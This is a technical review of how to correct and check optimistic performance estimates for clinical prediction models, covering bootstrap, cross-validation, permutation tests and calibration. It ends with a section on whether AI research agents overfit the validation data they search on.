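Here $\hat\pi_i$ is the predicted risk, and $\hat\lambda$ is a single number computed from all the predicted risks and the ratio of predictors to patients. If $\hat\lambda$ is 0.5, a readmitted patient with a predicted risk of 60% gets an adjusted risk of 55%. The analyst then scores the adjusted risks. The adjustment resembles the leave-one-out shortcut for least squares, but uses the same factor for every patient. Park and Lee proved that the adjustment works for normally distributed predictors and some other designs, and also found distributions for which it stays biased.

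### Testing the corrections on small samples from large registries

Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, compared the bootstrap with several kinds of cross-validation on real patient data. They divided two large datasets into many small ones, with about five events per parameter and four controls per case. In each small dataset, they fitted a logistic model and estimated its C-statistic with each method. They used the model's C-statistic on all the other small datasets combined as the true value.

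One dataset came from Scottish maternity records, with emergency caesarean delivery as the outcome and five predictors, such as the mother's age and height. It supplied 150 small datasets, each with about 25 cases and 102 controls. The apparent C-statistic averaged 0.741 and the true one 0.681. A model fitted to all the women scored 0.711, so half of the 0.060 gap came from apparent scores that were too high and half from small samples producing worse models. In the other dataset, on screening for Down syndrome with three predictors, the apparent C-statistic averaged 0.915 and the true one 0.886.

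The bootstrap and ten-fold cross-validation had no significant bias in either dataset, but their stability differed greatly when Smith and colleagues ran each method 50 times on one of the small caesarean datasets.

| Method | Standard deviation of 50 results | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold, one run | 0.042 | 0.594 to 0.773 |
| Ten-fold, 20 repetitions | 0.009 | 0.669 to 0.707 |
| Bootstrap, 200 resamples | 0.004 | 0.686 to 0.700 |

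An analyst who ran ten-fold cross-validation only once could have concluded that the model was anything from nearly useless to fairly good. Each fold contained only two or three cases, so its C-statistic depended on about 26 pairs of patients. Averaging 20 runs should divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}$, which gives the observed value of 0.009. Reducing it to 0.004, the bootstrap's standard deviation, would take about 110 runs.

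These standard deviations measure only the randomness of the splits and resamples. For the two stable methods, Smith and colleagues found that most of the error came from having so few patients.

In separate simulations, Smith and colleagues varied the number of events and the strength of the predictors. With an EPP of 10 or more, the methods had similar bias, except that the bootstrap was optimistic for a very weak model with a true C-statistic of 0.61. With an EPP of 5 or less, the bootstrap tended to be optimistic and cross-validation pessimistic. The bootstrap was more biased, but its mean squared error was generally lower in the hardest settings because its estimates varied less.

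### Why leave-one-out understates the C-statistic

Leave-one-out estimates were too low in both registries. The cause is easiest to see in a model without predictors, where everyone's predicted risk is the event rate in the training data. When the hospital analyst leaves out one of the 30 readmitted patients, the other 99 include 29 readmissions, so the predicted risk is 29.3%. When the analyst leaves out one of the 70 other patients, the predicted risk is 30/99, or 30.3%. Every readmitted patient therefore gets a lower risk than every other patient, and the C-statistic is zero instead of 0.5.

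Useful predictors mask most of this effect, but it still lowers the C-statistic, especially for weak models in small samples. The Brier score hardly changes, because shifting a predicted risk by one percentage point has little effect on it, whereas the same shift changes the C-statistic if it reverses the order of two patients.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation solves the problem by leaving out one patient with the event and one without it, and checking whether the model ranks that pair correctly. In the example, both patients get a risk of 29/98. The tie counts as half, so the C-statistic is 0.5. Smith and colleagues found the method about as accurate as the bootstrap and repeated ten-fold cross-validation. Leave-pair-out gives the same answer every time, but it needs one model for each pair, which means 2,100 models for the hospital data.

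O'Connell and Speiser recommend paired K-fold for the AUC as an alternative that takes less computation. The analyst divides the readmitted patients into ten groups and the other patients into ten more, then holds out each combination of one group from each class in turn. This requires fitting 100 models and tests each of the 2,100 pairs once, whereas ordinary ten-fold cross-validation tests 210 of them.

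### How many events does the bootstrap need?

Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, tested the bootstrap on records of 16,237 patients with heart failure, 32% of whom died within a year. They drew 1,000 samples at each number of events per predictor (EPP) from 5 to 100, fitted a logistic model with ten predictors to each sample, and measured its true performance on the remaining patients. At an EPP of 10, or about 313 patients, the apparent C-statistic averaged 0.763 and the true one 0.725. The bootstrap estimate was about 0.004 too high. From an EPP of 20, it was practically the same as the true value. Using 500 resamples instead of 100 made almost no difference.

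They also tested split-sample validation, which fits the model to a random half of the patients and scores it on the other half. Its estimates were too low by 0.034 at an EPP of 5 and by 0.009 at an EPP of 20. The estimates also varied so much that their mean squared error was larger than that of the uncorrected apparent score. Their bias and variance were about the same as for a bootstrap in a study half the size.

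Iba and colleagues checked whether the bootstrap also works for other fitting methods. They simulated patients similar to those in the heart-attack data and compared six approaches: ordinary logistic regression, stepwise selection of predictors, ridge, lasso, elastic net (which combines the ridge and lasso penalties) and Firth's method, which uses a mild penalty to reduce bias in the coefficients. They ran 80 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each and repeated all tuning and selection in every resample.

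With an EPP of 10 or more, Harrell's correction and the two .632 estimators performed well and gave similar results for every fitting method. With an EPP of 3 to 5, the results depended on how common the event was. Harrell's correction and .632 typically overestimated the C-statistic of eight-predictor models by 0.03 to 0.04 when half of the patients had the event, but their bias was at most about 0.01 when one patient in 16 had it. At an EPP of 3, an eight-predictor study has 48 patients if half have the event and 384 if one in 16 does, so there are far fewer patients per predictor when the event is common. This fits Park and Lee's theory, in which the remaining optimism depends on the ratio of predictors to patients.

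The .632+ estimator usually had less bias when the event was common, but it was slightly pessimistic when the event was rare. It also varied more. For eight-predictor ridge, lasso and elastic-net models with a common event and a low EPP, its root mean squared error was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two estimators. Iba and colleagues attribute this to the ten-fold cross-validation that set the penalties, which is unstable in small samples. Setting the penalties by leave-one-out cross-validation reduced the error of .632+ but increased that of Harrell's correction. Copies of one patient in a resample may add to the problem, because they can land in different tuning folds and make a weak penalty look better than it is.

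### Random forests and suicide risk

Flexible methods can fit their training data much more closely than logistic regression, so the overlap should matter more for them. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. They used more than 100 predictors and 9.6 million visits, 2,318 of which were followed by suicide. They then tested the forest on 3.8 million later visits.

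| Measure | Bootstrap-corrected | Cross-validated | Later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.878 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Suicides among the 10% of visits with the highest risk | 63.2% | 50.5% | 53.0% |

The bootstrap's 95% interval for the AUC was 0.861 to 0.890, well above the AUC on later visits. A health system relying on the bootstrap-corrected figures would have expected the tenth of visits with the highest predicted risk to include 63% of suicides, but it included 53%.

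The dataset included millions of visits but was small in terms of events. Coley and colleagues required at least 50,000 visits in each final group of a tree, but at the average rate only about 12 of those would be followed by suicide. The trees could therefore still fit chance patterns in the events. Each resample contained about 63% of the original observations, so scoring the forest trained on it against the original data mostly tested the forest on its training cases, an overlap that cross-validation avoided.

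Clinical practice changed over time, so the AUC on later visits is an imperfect measure of the model's true performance. For example, the share of visits with a depression questionnaire on record from the previous year rose from 13.5% to 43.3%. Such changes may explain part of the 0.021 gap between the cross-validated AUC and the AUC on later visits. The cross-validated AUC may also include a little selection optimism, since the same folds were used to choose among 12 combinations of settings. Neither problem explains why the bootstrap estimate was 0.046 higher than the cross-validated one on the same data.

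Coley and colleagues suspect that the .632 and .632+ estimators would also be too high in this setting. A simple calculation supports this. If a forest ranks its training cases perfectly and has an out-of-sample C-statistic of 0.83, the .632 estimate is 0.89 and the .632+ estimate is 0.88. The .632+ estimator gives no weight to the apparent score only when the model predicts no better than chance, and this forest does better than that. The study covers one dataset and one learner, and it cannot separate the effect of the forest from that of the rare outcome or the number of predictors. Its results are still a good reason to check a bootstrap correction against cross-validation whenever the learner is flexible.

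### Confidence intervals after the correction

A corrected score can be nearly unbiased and still have a misleading confidence interval. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method that repeats Harrell's correction inside many resamples and reports the middle 95% of the corrected scores. For the 17-predictor heart-attack model, this method gave a calibration slope interval of 0.877 to 0.924, which seems to show that the predictions are too extreme.

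This interval is far too narrow. Unpenalized logistic regression always has an apparent slope of 1, so the corrected slope is 1 minus the average optimism, which hardly changes between resamples. The slope of the final model in new patients varies much more, because chance makes its coefficients too large in some samples and too small in others.

Takano and colleagues instead measure the error of the correction. In each resample, they compute the new model's corrected score and subtract that model's actual score on the original data. The spread of these errors sets the width of the interval, which runs from 0.755 to 1.053 for the same slope. In simulations with 40 events per predictor, the older intervals contained the true calibration values about 15% to 20% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for the new intervals for the slope and intercept.

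The new method requires refitting the model about 100,000 times. A shortcut that reuses the original estimate of optimism needs only 1,000 refits, but its confidence intervals are too narrow in small samples. With one event per predictor, its intervals for the AUC were 23% narrower than those from the new method.

### Choosing a method

The table applies to a procedure that the analyst can repeat in full. If the analyst also picks the best of several models, the repetition has to include that choice.

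| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Regression, EPP of 10 or more | Harrell's correction or repeated ten-fold cross-validation |
| Regression, EPP of 5 or less | Repeated cross-validation for less bias, the bootstrap for less variable estimates |
| Random forests and other flexible learners | Cross-validation, repeated if events are few |
| C-statistic with very few events | Leave-pair-out or paired K-fold, not leave-one-out |
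| Calibration slope in a small regression study | Harrell's correction, because each fold has too few events to estimate a slope |
| Over 100,000 events, under 100 predictors | The apparent score |

The last row follows Steyerberg (2018, *Validation in prediction research*), who considers the optimism negligible at that size. This assumes a model of modest complexity that cannot memorise its training data.

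Simulation results differ most for small regression studies. Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*, drew samples with 5 to 80 events per predictor from a heart-attack trial and judged the bootstrap best overall. Smith and colleagues found cross-validation less biased at the low end of that range. Part of the disagreement is over whether the best method is the one with the smallest squared error or the least bias. For a single study, the bootstrap's smaller squared error is an advantage. In a review that averages many small studies, random errors largely cancel but the bootstrap's optimism does not, so repeated cross-validation is safer.

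The evidence on .632+ is also mixed. Iba and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Mondol and Rahman in which it did especially well for rare events. But in Iba and colleagues' own simulations, it was slightly pessimistic for rare events, and its total error was no smaller than that of Harrell's correction.

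## Which checks reveal that a cross-validated score is too good?

The most informative check on existing data is usually to shuffle the outcomes and rerun the whole procedure, because any predictive skill that remains must come from a fault. Several other common checks detect overfitting, but a model can overfit without its cross-validated score being too good. Testing the model on new data can expose most faults at once, but the test needs at least 100 events to be useful.

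### The gap between apparent and cross-validated scores

If the final model scores much higher on its own training data than in cross-validation, that is a sign of overfitting, not of biased cross-validation.

Leakage narrows this gap because it raises the cross-validated score towards the apparent one. In the example with 5,000 random predictors, the nearest-neighbour classifier has an apparent error of zero. The gap is 3 percentage points if the analyst chooses the predictors before making the folds, and about 50 points if the choice is repeated in every fold. With a flexible method and a small dataset, a very narrow gap is therefore more suspicious than a wide one.

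### Shuffling the outcomes

Shuffling breaks any real connection between predictors and outcomes. For the hospital data, the check runs as follows.

1. The analyst shuffles the readmission column in the raw data, so that each patient gets a randomly chosen patient's outcome.
2. The analyst reruns the entire procedure, including cleaning, choice of predictors, tuning and cross-validation, and records the score.
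3. The analyst repeats this about 20 times to find the average score, or several hundred times to calculate a p-value.

When the outcomes are shuffled, the average C-statistic should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher average means that the procedure overstates performance. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier reaches 93.3% accuracy on random labels when features are selected before the data are split into folds, and 51.7% when they are selected inside the folds. The check also detects selection optimism, as in Varma and Simon's experiments on pure noise. Subtracting the excess on shuffled data from the real score would usually overcorrect, because optimism is usually smaller when the predictors have real skill.

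Shuffling the outcomes 20 times is enough to find a large fault. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) used wrist movements to identify depression in 55 people. The AUC on shuffled outcomes had a standard deviation of about 0.105, so the average over 20 shuffles would be accurate to within about 0.05.

The average score on shuffled outcomes can differ slightly from 0.5 for a harmless reason. Alve's shuffled scores at first averaged 0.471 because the folds balanced the original outcomes instead of the shuffled ones. Making new folds after each shuffle brought the average close to 0.5.

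### Calculating the p-value

If $b$ of $m$ shuffles score at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The added ones count the real data. If the predictors are unrelated to the outcomes, the real arrangement of outcomes is one more random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $m+1$ scores. If 4 of 99 shuffles score at least as well as the real data, the real score is in the top five of 100, and the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. If none do, the p-value is 0.01.

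Phipson and Smyth report in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2010) that most published permutation p-values are computed without the correction and are too small by about $1/m$. Some software returns a p-value of exactly zero.

Alve's depression classifier had an AUC of 0.928. None of 201 shuffles reached that, so the p-value was 1/202, or 0.005. A second classifier used smartphone data from 38 students, seven of whom had depression, and had an AUC of 0.636. Nine of 57 shuffles had an AUC at least that high, so its p-value was 10/58, or 0.17.

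### What each shuffle has to repeat

A permutation test gives p-values that are too small if its shuffles leave out the choice of model. Alve simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect and let the analyst choose among eight models. When the shuffles refitted only the winning model, 24% of studies were significant at the 5% level, compared with 4% when every shuffle repeated the choice. These percentages are rough, as each comes from at most 30 simulated studies. They differ because the winning model's real score is partly due to luck in the selection, and the shuffled scores include that luck only if each shuffle repeats the choice.

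Some analysts keep the fitted model and shuffle only the test outcomes, which takes much less computation than retraining after each shuffle. According to *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016), this tests whether that particular classifier differs from chance, whereas retraining tests whether any classifier can learn something from the data. In simulations for the R package *bioLeak*, shuffling against fixed predictions gave false positives in 6% of datasets with 10 predictors and 10.5% of those with 100.

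*PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for rebuilding published models, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining. An AUC well above 0.5 then points to leakage or an error in the evaluation. An AUC near 0.5 is less reassuring if the test labels are not shuffled too. For example, if one predictor is a copy of the outcome, shuffling removes its association with the training labels, so this version of the check would miss the leak.

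When people contribute several records each, the analyst should shuffle outcomes between people, so that all of a person's records get the same new outcome. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, did this with voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. They split the recordings at random, so each person's voice was in both the training and test data. The shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95, although the labels were no longer related to the disease. The real AUC was in the middle of the shuffled ones, so the classifier was recognising people and had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's. Shuffling the recordings individually would have hidden this, because recordings of the same voice would have received different labels.

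When outcomes come in long runs over time, shuffling the labels needs to keep those runs intact, because ordinary shuffling would break them up and exaggerate the difference between the real and shuffled scores. *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* preserved the runs by moving each patient's whole sequence of labels forward by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the start.

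### Why a significant p-value does not rule out leakage

A small p-value means that the real score is higher than the shuffled scores, but leakage can cause this even when the model has no skill. Suppose the hospital analyst uses all 100 outcomes to pick the best three of 30 useless laboratory values before shuffling the outcomes. The three values match the real outcomes by chance but are unrelated to the shuffled ones, so the shuffled scores centre on 0.5 and the real score looks significant. If the analyst repeats the selection after every shuffle, the shuffled scores rise above 0.5, which reveals the leak.

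Some leaks are already in the data, so rerunning the code on shuffled outcomes doesn't recreate them. *bioLeak* includes a test on 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies, with three-year survival as the outcome. A sound procedure had an AUC of 0.610. A deliberately leaky one, whose predictors included a noisy copy of the outcome, had an AUC of 0.810. Both had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles, and both sets of shuffled scores centred on 0.5.

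In the simulations for *bioLeak*, a significant result pointed to leakage when the predictors had no real signal. With 100 cases per dataset, the test was then significant in 85% to 100% of runs with three kinds of leak and in 8% of runs without one. When the predictors had real signal, 84% of the leak-free runs were significant too. Analysts rarely know in advance that there is no signal, so they can't treat significance as evidence for or against a leak.

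A procedure can also pass the test because its task is too easy. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) selected ten genes that separated patients with sepsis from healthy people with an AUC of 1.000 in a second cohort. None of 1,000 shuffles matched this, but 12.5% of 2,000 random ten-gene panels did. The classifier had found a real difference, but its perfect score was not evidence that those ten genes were special.

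### Flat minus nested score

The analyst can measure selection optimism by running the same search twice, once with flat cross-validation and once with the search repeated inside every outer fold. If the flat score is clearly better than the nested one, it is too good. Both versions should use the same outer folds, so that the models train on the same number of patients and the random effects of the split largely cancel. Repeating the comparison on new folds shows whether a small difference is stable.

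The difference reflects only the choices that the inner loop repeats. If the analyst removed awkward patients or screened predictors before splitting the data, both scores are too good and the difference between them may be close to zero.

### Random minus grouped or time-ordered score

The analyst scores the procedure with random folds, then with folds that keep each person, hospital or period together. A much higher score on random folds suggests that the model benefits from having related cases in both the training and test folds. Baygin and colleagues classified brain-wave segments from 30 people with 97.0% accuracy on random folds, but 71.0% when each person was held out in turn. In the ovarian cancer data, the AUC fell from 0.717 with random folds to 0.682 when one study was held out at a time, with no leaky predictors in either version.

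Part of such a difference may have causes other than optimism. A held-out study may have different patients or laboratory methods, which makes prediction harder, and a time-ordered split may leave fewer cases for training. The analyst can match the training sizes and use Chaibub Neto and colleagues' shuffle to measure how much a model gains from recognising people.

Grouped folds keep related cases on the same side of a split only if the analyst knows they are related. In the ovarian cancer data, holding out whole studies still left 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples on opposite sides of a split. The number depends on the similarity threshold, and some pairs may be similar tumours from different patients. But public datasets often contain the same patient more than once, so searching for near-duplicates is useful even with grouped folds.

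### Calibration slope

The analyst collects each patient's held-out prediction, converts it to log-odds $\hat\eta_i$, and fits

$$\log\frac{P(y_i=1)}{P(y_i=0)} = a + b\,\hat\eta_i.$$

A slope $b$ well below 1 is a sign of overfitting. Martin and colleagues explain that fixing $b$ at 1 and estimating only $a$ tests whether the average predicted risk is correct, and that a negative $a$ means the predictions are too high overall.

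A low out-of-fold slope is evidence that the model's predicted risks are too extreme, but not that its cross-validated score is too good. A good slope doesn't rule out leakage, because a leaked predictor works in the held-out folds too. If the hospital analyst picks the best three of 30 useless laboratory values using all the data, the likelihood-ratio statistic will be about 12. The shrinkage formula then gives an estimate of roughly $1 - 3/12 = 0.75$ for the out-of-fold slope, which looks like mild overfitting, but in new patients the slope would be zero on average. A sharp drop in slope from the held-out folds to new patients from the same population is therefore a warning of leakage.

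Pooling predictions from different folds can distort performance estimates. In one of Kolev and colleagues' tests, the AUC was 0.730 when they averaged it over the folds but 0.632 when they pooled the raw predictions, because each fold's model had a different baseline. Giving each fold its own intercept in the calibration regression removes these differences. The calibration slope is also noisy in small samples, so Martin and colleagues recommend reporting how much it varies across bootstrap refits, even when a study meets the minimum sample size.

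### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against the number of training cases. The analyst draws random subsets of several sizes, runs the whole procedure on each, and plots the apparent and held-out scores, averaged over many subsets. For least squares with 20 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the earlier formulas give these expected errors:

| Training cases | Apparent error | Error on new cases |
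|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

If the training and held-out error curves are still far apart at the full sample size and the held-out error is still falling, the model overfits and more data should help. If the curves have nearly met, more patients will add little, and any improvement has to come from better predictors or a different model.

A cross-validated score that gets worse as the sample grows is suspicious, because larger samples reduce selection optimism but usually improve real skill. If an analyst scores 20 models with no skill independently and reports the best, the expected reported accuracy is 69% with 25 cases, 59% with 100 and 55% with 400. The analyst has to repeat the search at every sample size to see this decline. The pattern doesn't prove selection optimism, because an unpenalised model with about as many parameters as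 cases can also get worse with more data.

With the smallest samples, a classifier's error needs to be compared with chance. *Predicting Classifier Performance with Limited Training Data*, which concerns computer-aided diagnosis of breast and prostate cancer, compares the error at each training size with the errors of classifiers trained on random labels. This shows the size at which the classifier starts to do better than chance. Learning curves can't reveal a leak that inflates the score equally at every size, such as a predictor recorded after the outcome.

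### Prediction instability

An instability plot shows how much each patient's predicted risk depends on the particular sample. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) recommends the following steps.

1. The analyst records the original model's predicted risk for every patient.
2. The analyst draws a bootstrap sample of the same size and repeats the whole modelling procedure on it.
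3. The new model predicts the risk of every patient in the original data.
4. The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. The analyst plots each patient's new predictions against the original one and calculates the average absolute difference.

They applied this to a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, with eight predictors and a lasso penalty. They fitted it once to 40,830 patients and once to a random 500 of them, 35 of whom died.

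| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent C-statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average change in predicted risk, percentage points | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Largest average change for any patient, percentage points | 2.7 | 14 |
| Range of refitted risks for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

The smaller study had the higher C-statistic but far less reliable predictions. 95% of the refitted models had C-statistics between 0.77 and 0.82 when applied to the 500 patients. The C-statistic can therefore be stable even when the predicted risks are very unstable, because it summarises the ranking of all patients together.

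Simulations confirm that the instability is not a product of the bootstrap. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, drew 1,000 separate samples at each of several sizes and fitted a lasso model with one useful predictor and ten noise predictors to each sample. With 100 people per sample, predictions for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. At 385 people, the calculated minimum sample size, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individuals' predicted risks still varied a lot. Even with 5,000 people, predictions for a person with a 50% true risk could be off by about 10 percentage points.

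How much instability matters depends on the decision. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child had a predicted risk of 20%, and refitted models gave risks of 10% to 30%. The whole range was above the 8% threshold for high risk, so the child's classification didn't change.

Some methods give different predictions even when the data stay the same, because they start from random numbers. To separate this variation from variation caused by changes in the data, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrains each model 100 times on resampled data and 100 times on the same data with only the random seed changed.

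Instability is evidence of too little data, not of biased cross-validation. A leak can even make predictions more stable, because every refitted model relies on the same leaked predictor. The selected predictors can also vary while the score stays stable. When Kolev and colleagues repeated their gene selection in 200 bootstrap samples, they got 109 different genes, but the AUC in the second cohort was 1.000 for all but one sample.

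### An inventory of everything tried

The analyst lists every combination of algorithm, settings, predictors, outcome definition, exclusion rule and random seed that produced a score, including abandoned attempts. If the $M$ combinations on the list yield equally good models, the best one could have a lead of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\,a_M$ by luck.

Suppose the hospital analyst tried five algorithms with four sets of predictors and five settings each, or 100 combinations. Their accuracies average 70%, and the best is 78%. With 100 patients, each accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and differ only by chance, the best should beat the average by $4.6 \times 0.71 \times 2.51$, or about eight points, so luck alone could explain the whole lead. Chance alone should also give the scores a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and a much larger spread suggests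 that some combinations really are better.

Without new data, this is the only check that covers choices made by hand, but it depends on a complete record. Alve notes that shuffling can't correct for changes the analyst made to the procedure after seeing earlier results. The remedies for such changes are to register the analysis in advance or test it on new people.

### New data

The analyst freezes the model, applies it to patients not used to develop it, and compares its score and calibration slope with the cross-validated ones. A large fall is strong evidence of optimism if the new patients come from the same population. If they come from a different population, the fall may instead reflect differences between the two groups.

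Small validation studies can't show whether a cross-validated score is too good. Steyerberg criticises a leukaemia study that tested its model on ten patients and perfectly separated the three who relapsed from the seven who didn't. In simulations of such tests, a model with a true C-statistic of only 0.7 achieved perfect separation 6% of the time. The table shows the range containing 95% of the estimated C-statistics when 30% of patients had the event.

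| Events in new data | True C-statistic 0.7 | True C-statistic 0.8 | True C-statistic 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

Steyerberg recommends that a validation study include at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more. If cross-validation gives a C-statistic of 0.85 and the true value is 0.80, 100 events may be too few to show the difference, but 500 should be enough. The calibration slope is harder to estimate. For a well-calibrated model with a C-statistic of 0.8 and an event rate of 30%, the large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.26 with 100 events and ±0.12 with 500. A study with 100 events can therefore distinguish a slope of 0.6 from the ideal value of 1, but it can't reliably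 do so for a slope of 0.85.

Early results can fall sharply in later studies. According to Steyerberg, a 70-gene test for breast cancer was tested on 19 patients in the first publication, with a reported relative risk of 18. Later studies found relative risks of 5.1 in 295 women and 2.4 in 6,693.

New data can also share a fault with the original data. Kolev and colleagues' second cohort came from another hospital and used different equipment, but the comparison was again between sepsis patients and healthy people. Age and sex alone separated those two groups with an AUC of 0.884. Doctors need to distinguish sepsis from other critical illness. When the researchers tested their procedure on intensive care patients without an infection, the AUC was 0.730 and the calibration slope was 0.24. At a threshold of 50%, the model labelled 70 of the 75 uninfected patients as septic.

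### Which check for which fault

The table shows which faults each check can detect.

| Check | Overfitted model | Selection optimism | Leak before the split | Related cases in different folds | Lucky result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent minus cross-validated score | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shuffled outcomes | No | Yes, if each shuffle repeats the search | Yes, if each shuffle repeats the leaky step | Yes, if shuffled by person | Partly, through the p-value |
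| Flat minus nested score | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random minus grouped score | No | No | No | Yes, for known groups | No |
| Out-of-fold calibration slope | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Learning curve | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Instability plot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Inventory of attempts | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New data with enough events | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the new data contain the same leak | Yes, if the people are new | Yes |

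A reader who has only the published paper can work through it in this order.

1. Find out whether the headline score is apparent, flat or nested, and how many events it rests on.
2. Look for steps that used the outcomes before the split, for several records per person, and for predictors that would not be available in practice.
3. Count the models, predictor sets and outcomes in the methods and supplement, and compare the winner's lead with what luck would produce.
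4. If the paper reports a permutation test, check what each shuffle repeated and where the shuffled scores centred, as well as the p-value.
5. Look for a calibration slope and for results in new patients, and count the events behind them.

With the data and code as well, a reader can test the procedure directly.

1. Search for duplicates and trace every use of the outcome in the code.
2. Shuffle the raw outcomes about 20 times, by person if necessary, and rerun everything. If the average score is clearly better than chance, find the fault before going further.
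3. Compare random folds with grouped or time-ordered ones, then flat with nested cross-validation.
4. Run several hundred shuffles if it is still unclear whether the model has any skill.
5. Use the calibration slope, learning curve and instability plot to decide whether the model needs more data.
6. Freeze the model and test it on new patients, with at least 100 events.

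## Do AI research agents overfit the validation data they search on?

AI research agents can overfit validation data badly when they can see its labels, but experiments have found little overfitting when agents see only scores from a large validation set. In these agents, a language model writes and runs code to train a prediction model, then uses the validation score to decide what to try next, sometimes repeating this hundreds of times. The score may come from cross-validation or a single held-out set. Noise in the score can still make an agent submit a worse model than the best one it found.

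### Why adaptive reuse can be worse than a long list

In adaptive reuse, each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones. This can produce far more optimism than picking the best of 100 models that were all chosen before the analyst saw any scores.

Suppose 100 validation patients have outcomes decided by coin toss, and an analyst who can't see the outcomes submits 101 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 62.5%. The analyst then reverses every guess in the sets that scored below 50%, which raises the average accuracy to about 54%, and submits the majority vote of all 101 sets. Because the vote combines many small advantages, it is right for about 79% of the validation patients, but it is right for only half of new patients. This one extra submission, which used the earlier scores, raised the optimism from about 12.5 to about 29 percentage points.

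*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites two remedies from 2015 that limit how much an analyst can learn from the scores. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues returns the training score unless the held-out score clearly differs from it. It then returns the held-out score with added noise. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competitions, releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the best so far. Under the Ladder, most of the 101 random submissions would get no new score, so the analyst wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

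Later studies found that ordinary reuse does much less harm than the worst case. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old images mostly carried over, so reuse was probably not the main cause of the drop. That year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

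One proposed explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, which reduces optimism the way correlated scores do for a fixed list. Another, from Bertran and colleagues, is that successful modelling strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words.

### What agents lose by choosing on validation scores

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and counts how often they would have won a medal. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) ran several agents on 22 of these competitions for 24 hours each. The agents scored their models by five-fold cross-validation and submitted the one with the best score. When the researchers instead picked the final submission by its test score, the medal rate was 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

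They also let the agents use test scores throughout the search. This brought no further gain for the two agents with more elaborate search methods. For the two greedy agents, which always try to improve the current best model, using test scores to choose the final model accounted for more than 60% of the gain. The agents had therefore often found a better model than the one they submitted.

The gain of 9 to 13 points from choosing by test score does not measure overfitting, because choosing this way also favors candidates that were lucky on the test set, and would raise the medal rate even if all candidates were equally good. Noise in the validation scores can also lead to the wrong choice of model without any overfitting. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), validation scores identified the solution with the better test performance only 72.2% of the time.

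Toledo and colleagues found a pattern that looks more like overfitting. As one greedy agent searched for longer, its medal rate based on validation scores kept rising, while its medal rate based on test scores levelled off and then fell slightly.

### Overfitting or noisy scoring?

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, investigated that decline by changing how their agent's models are scored. They split the labelled data once and used the same split for every candidate, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final model. A separate program calculated the scores, and the agent never saw the labels in either 10% portion.

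They compared this with letting the agent choose its own validation splits and report its own scores. The table shows the average percentile rank on 30 MLE-bench competitions, where 100 means first place.

| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent, with changing splits | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program, with fixed splits | 71.8 | 76.0 |

These averages differ by 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text reports gains of 13.0 and 18.4. With fixed scoring, the agent kept improving during the extra 48 hours.

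The untouched 10% and the data that guided the agent's search led to almost equally good choices of final model. If the agent had overfitted the search data, the untouched 10% should have led to much better choices. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. Choosing by test score would still have gained about four percentile points, but part of that gain is luck on the test set.

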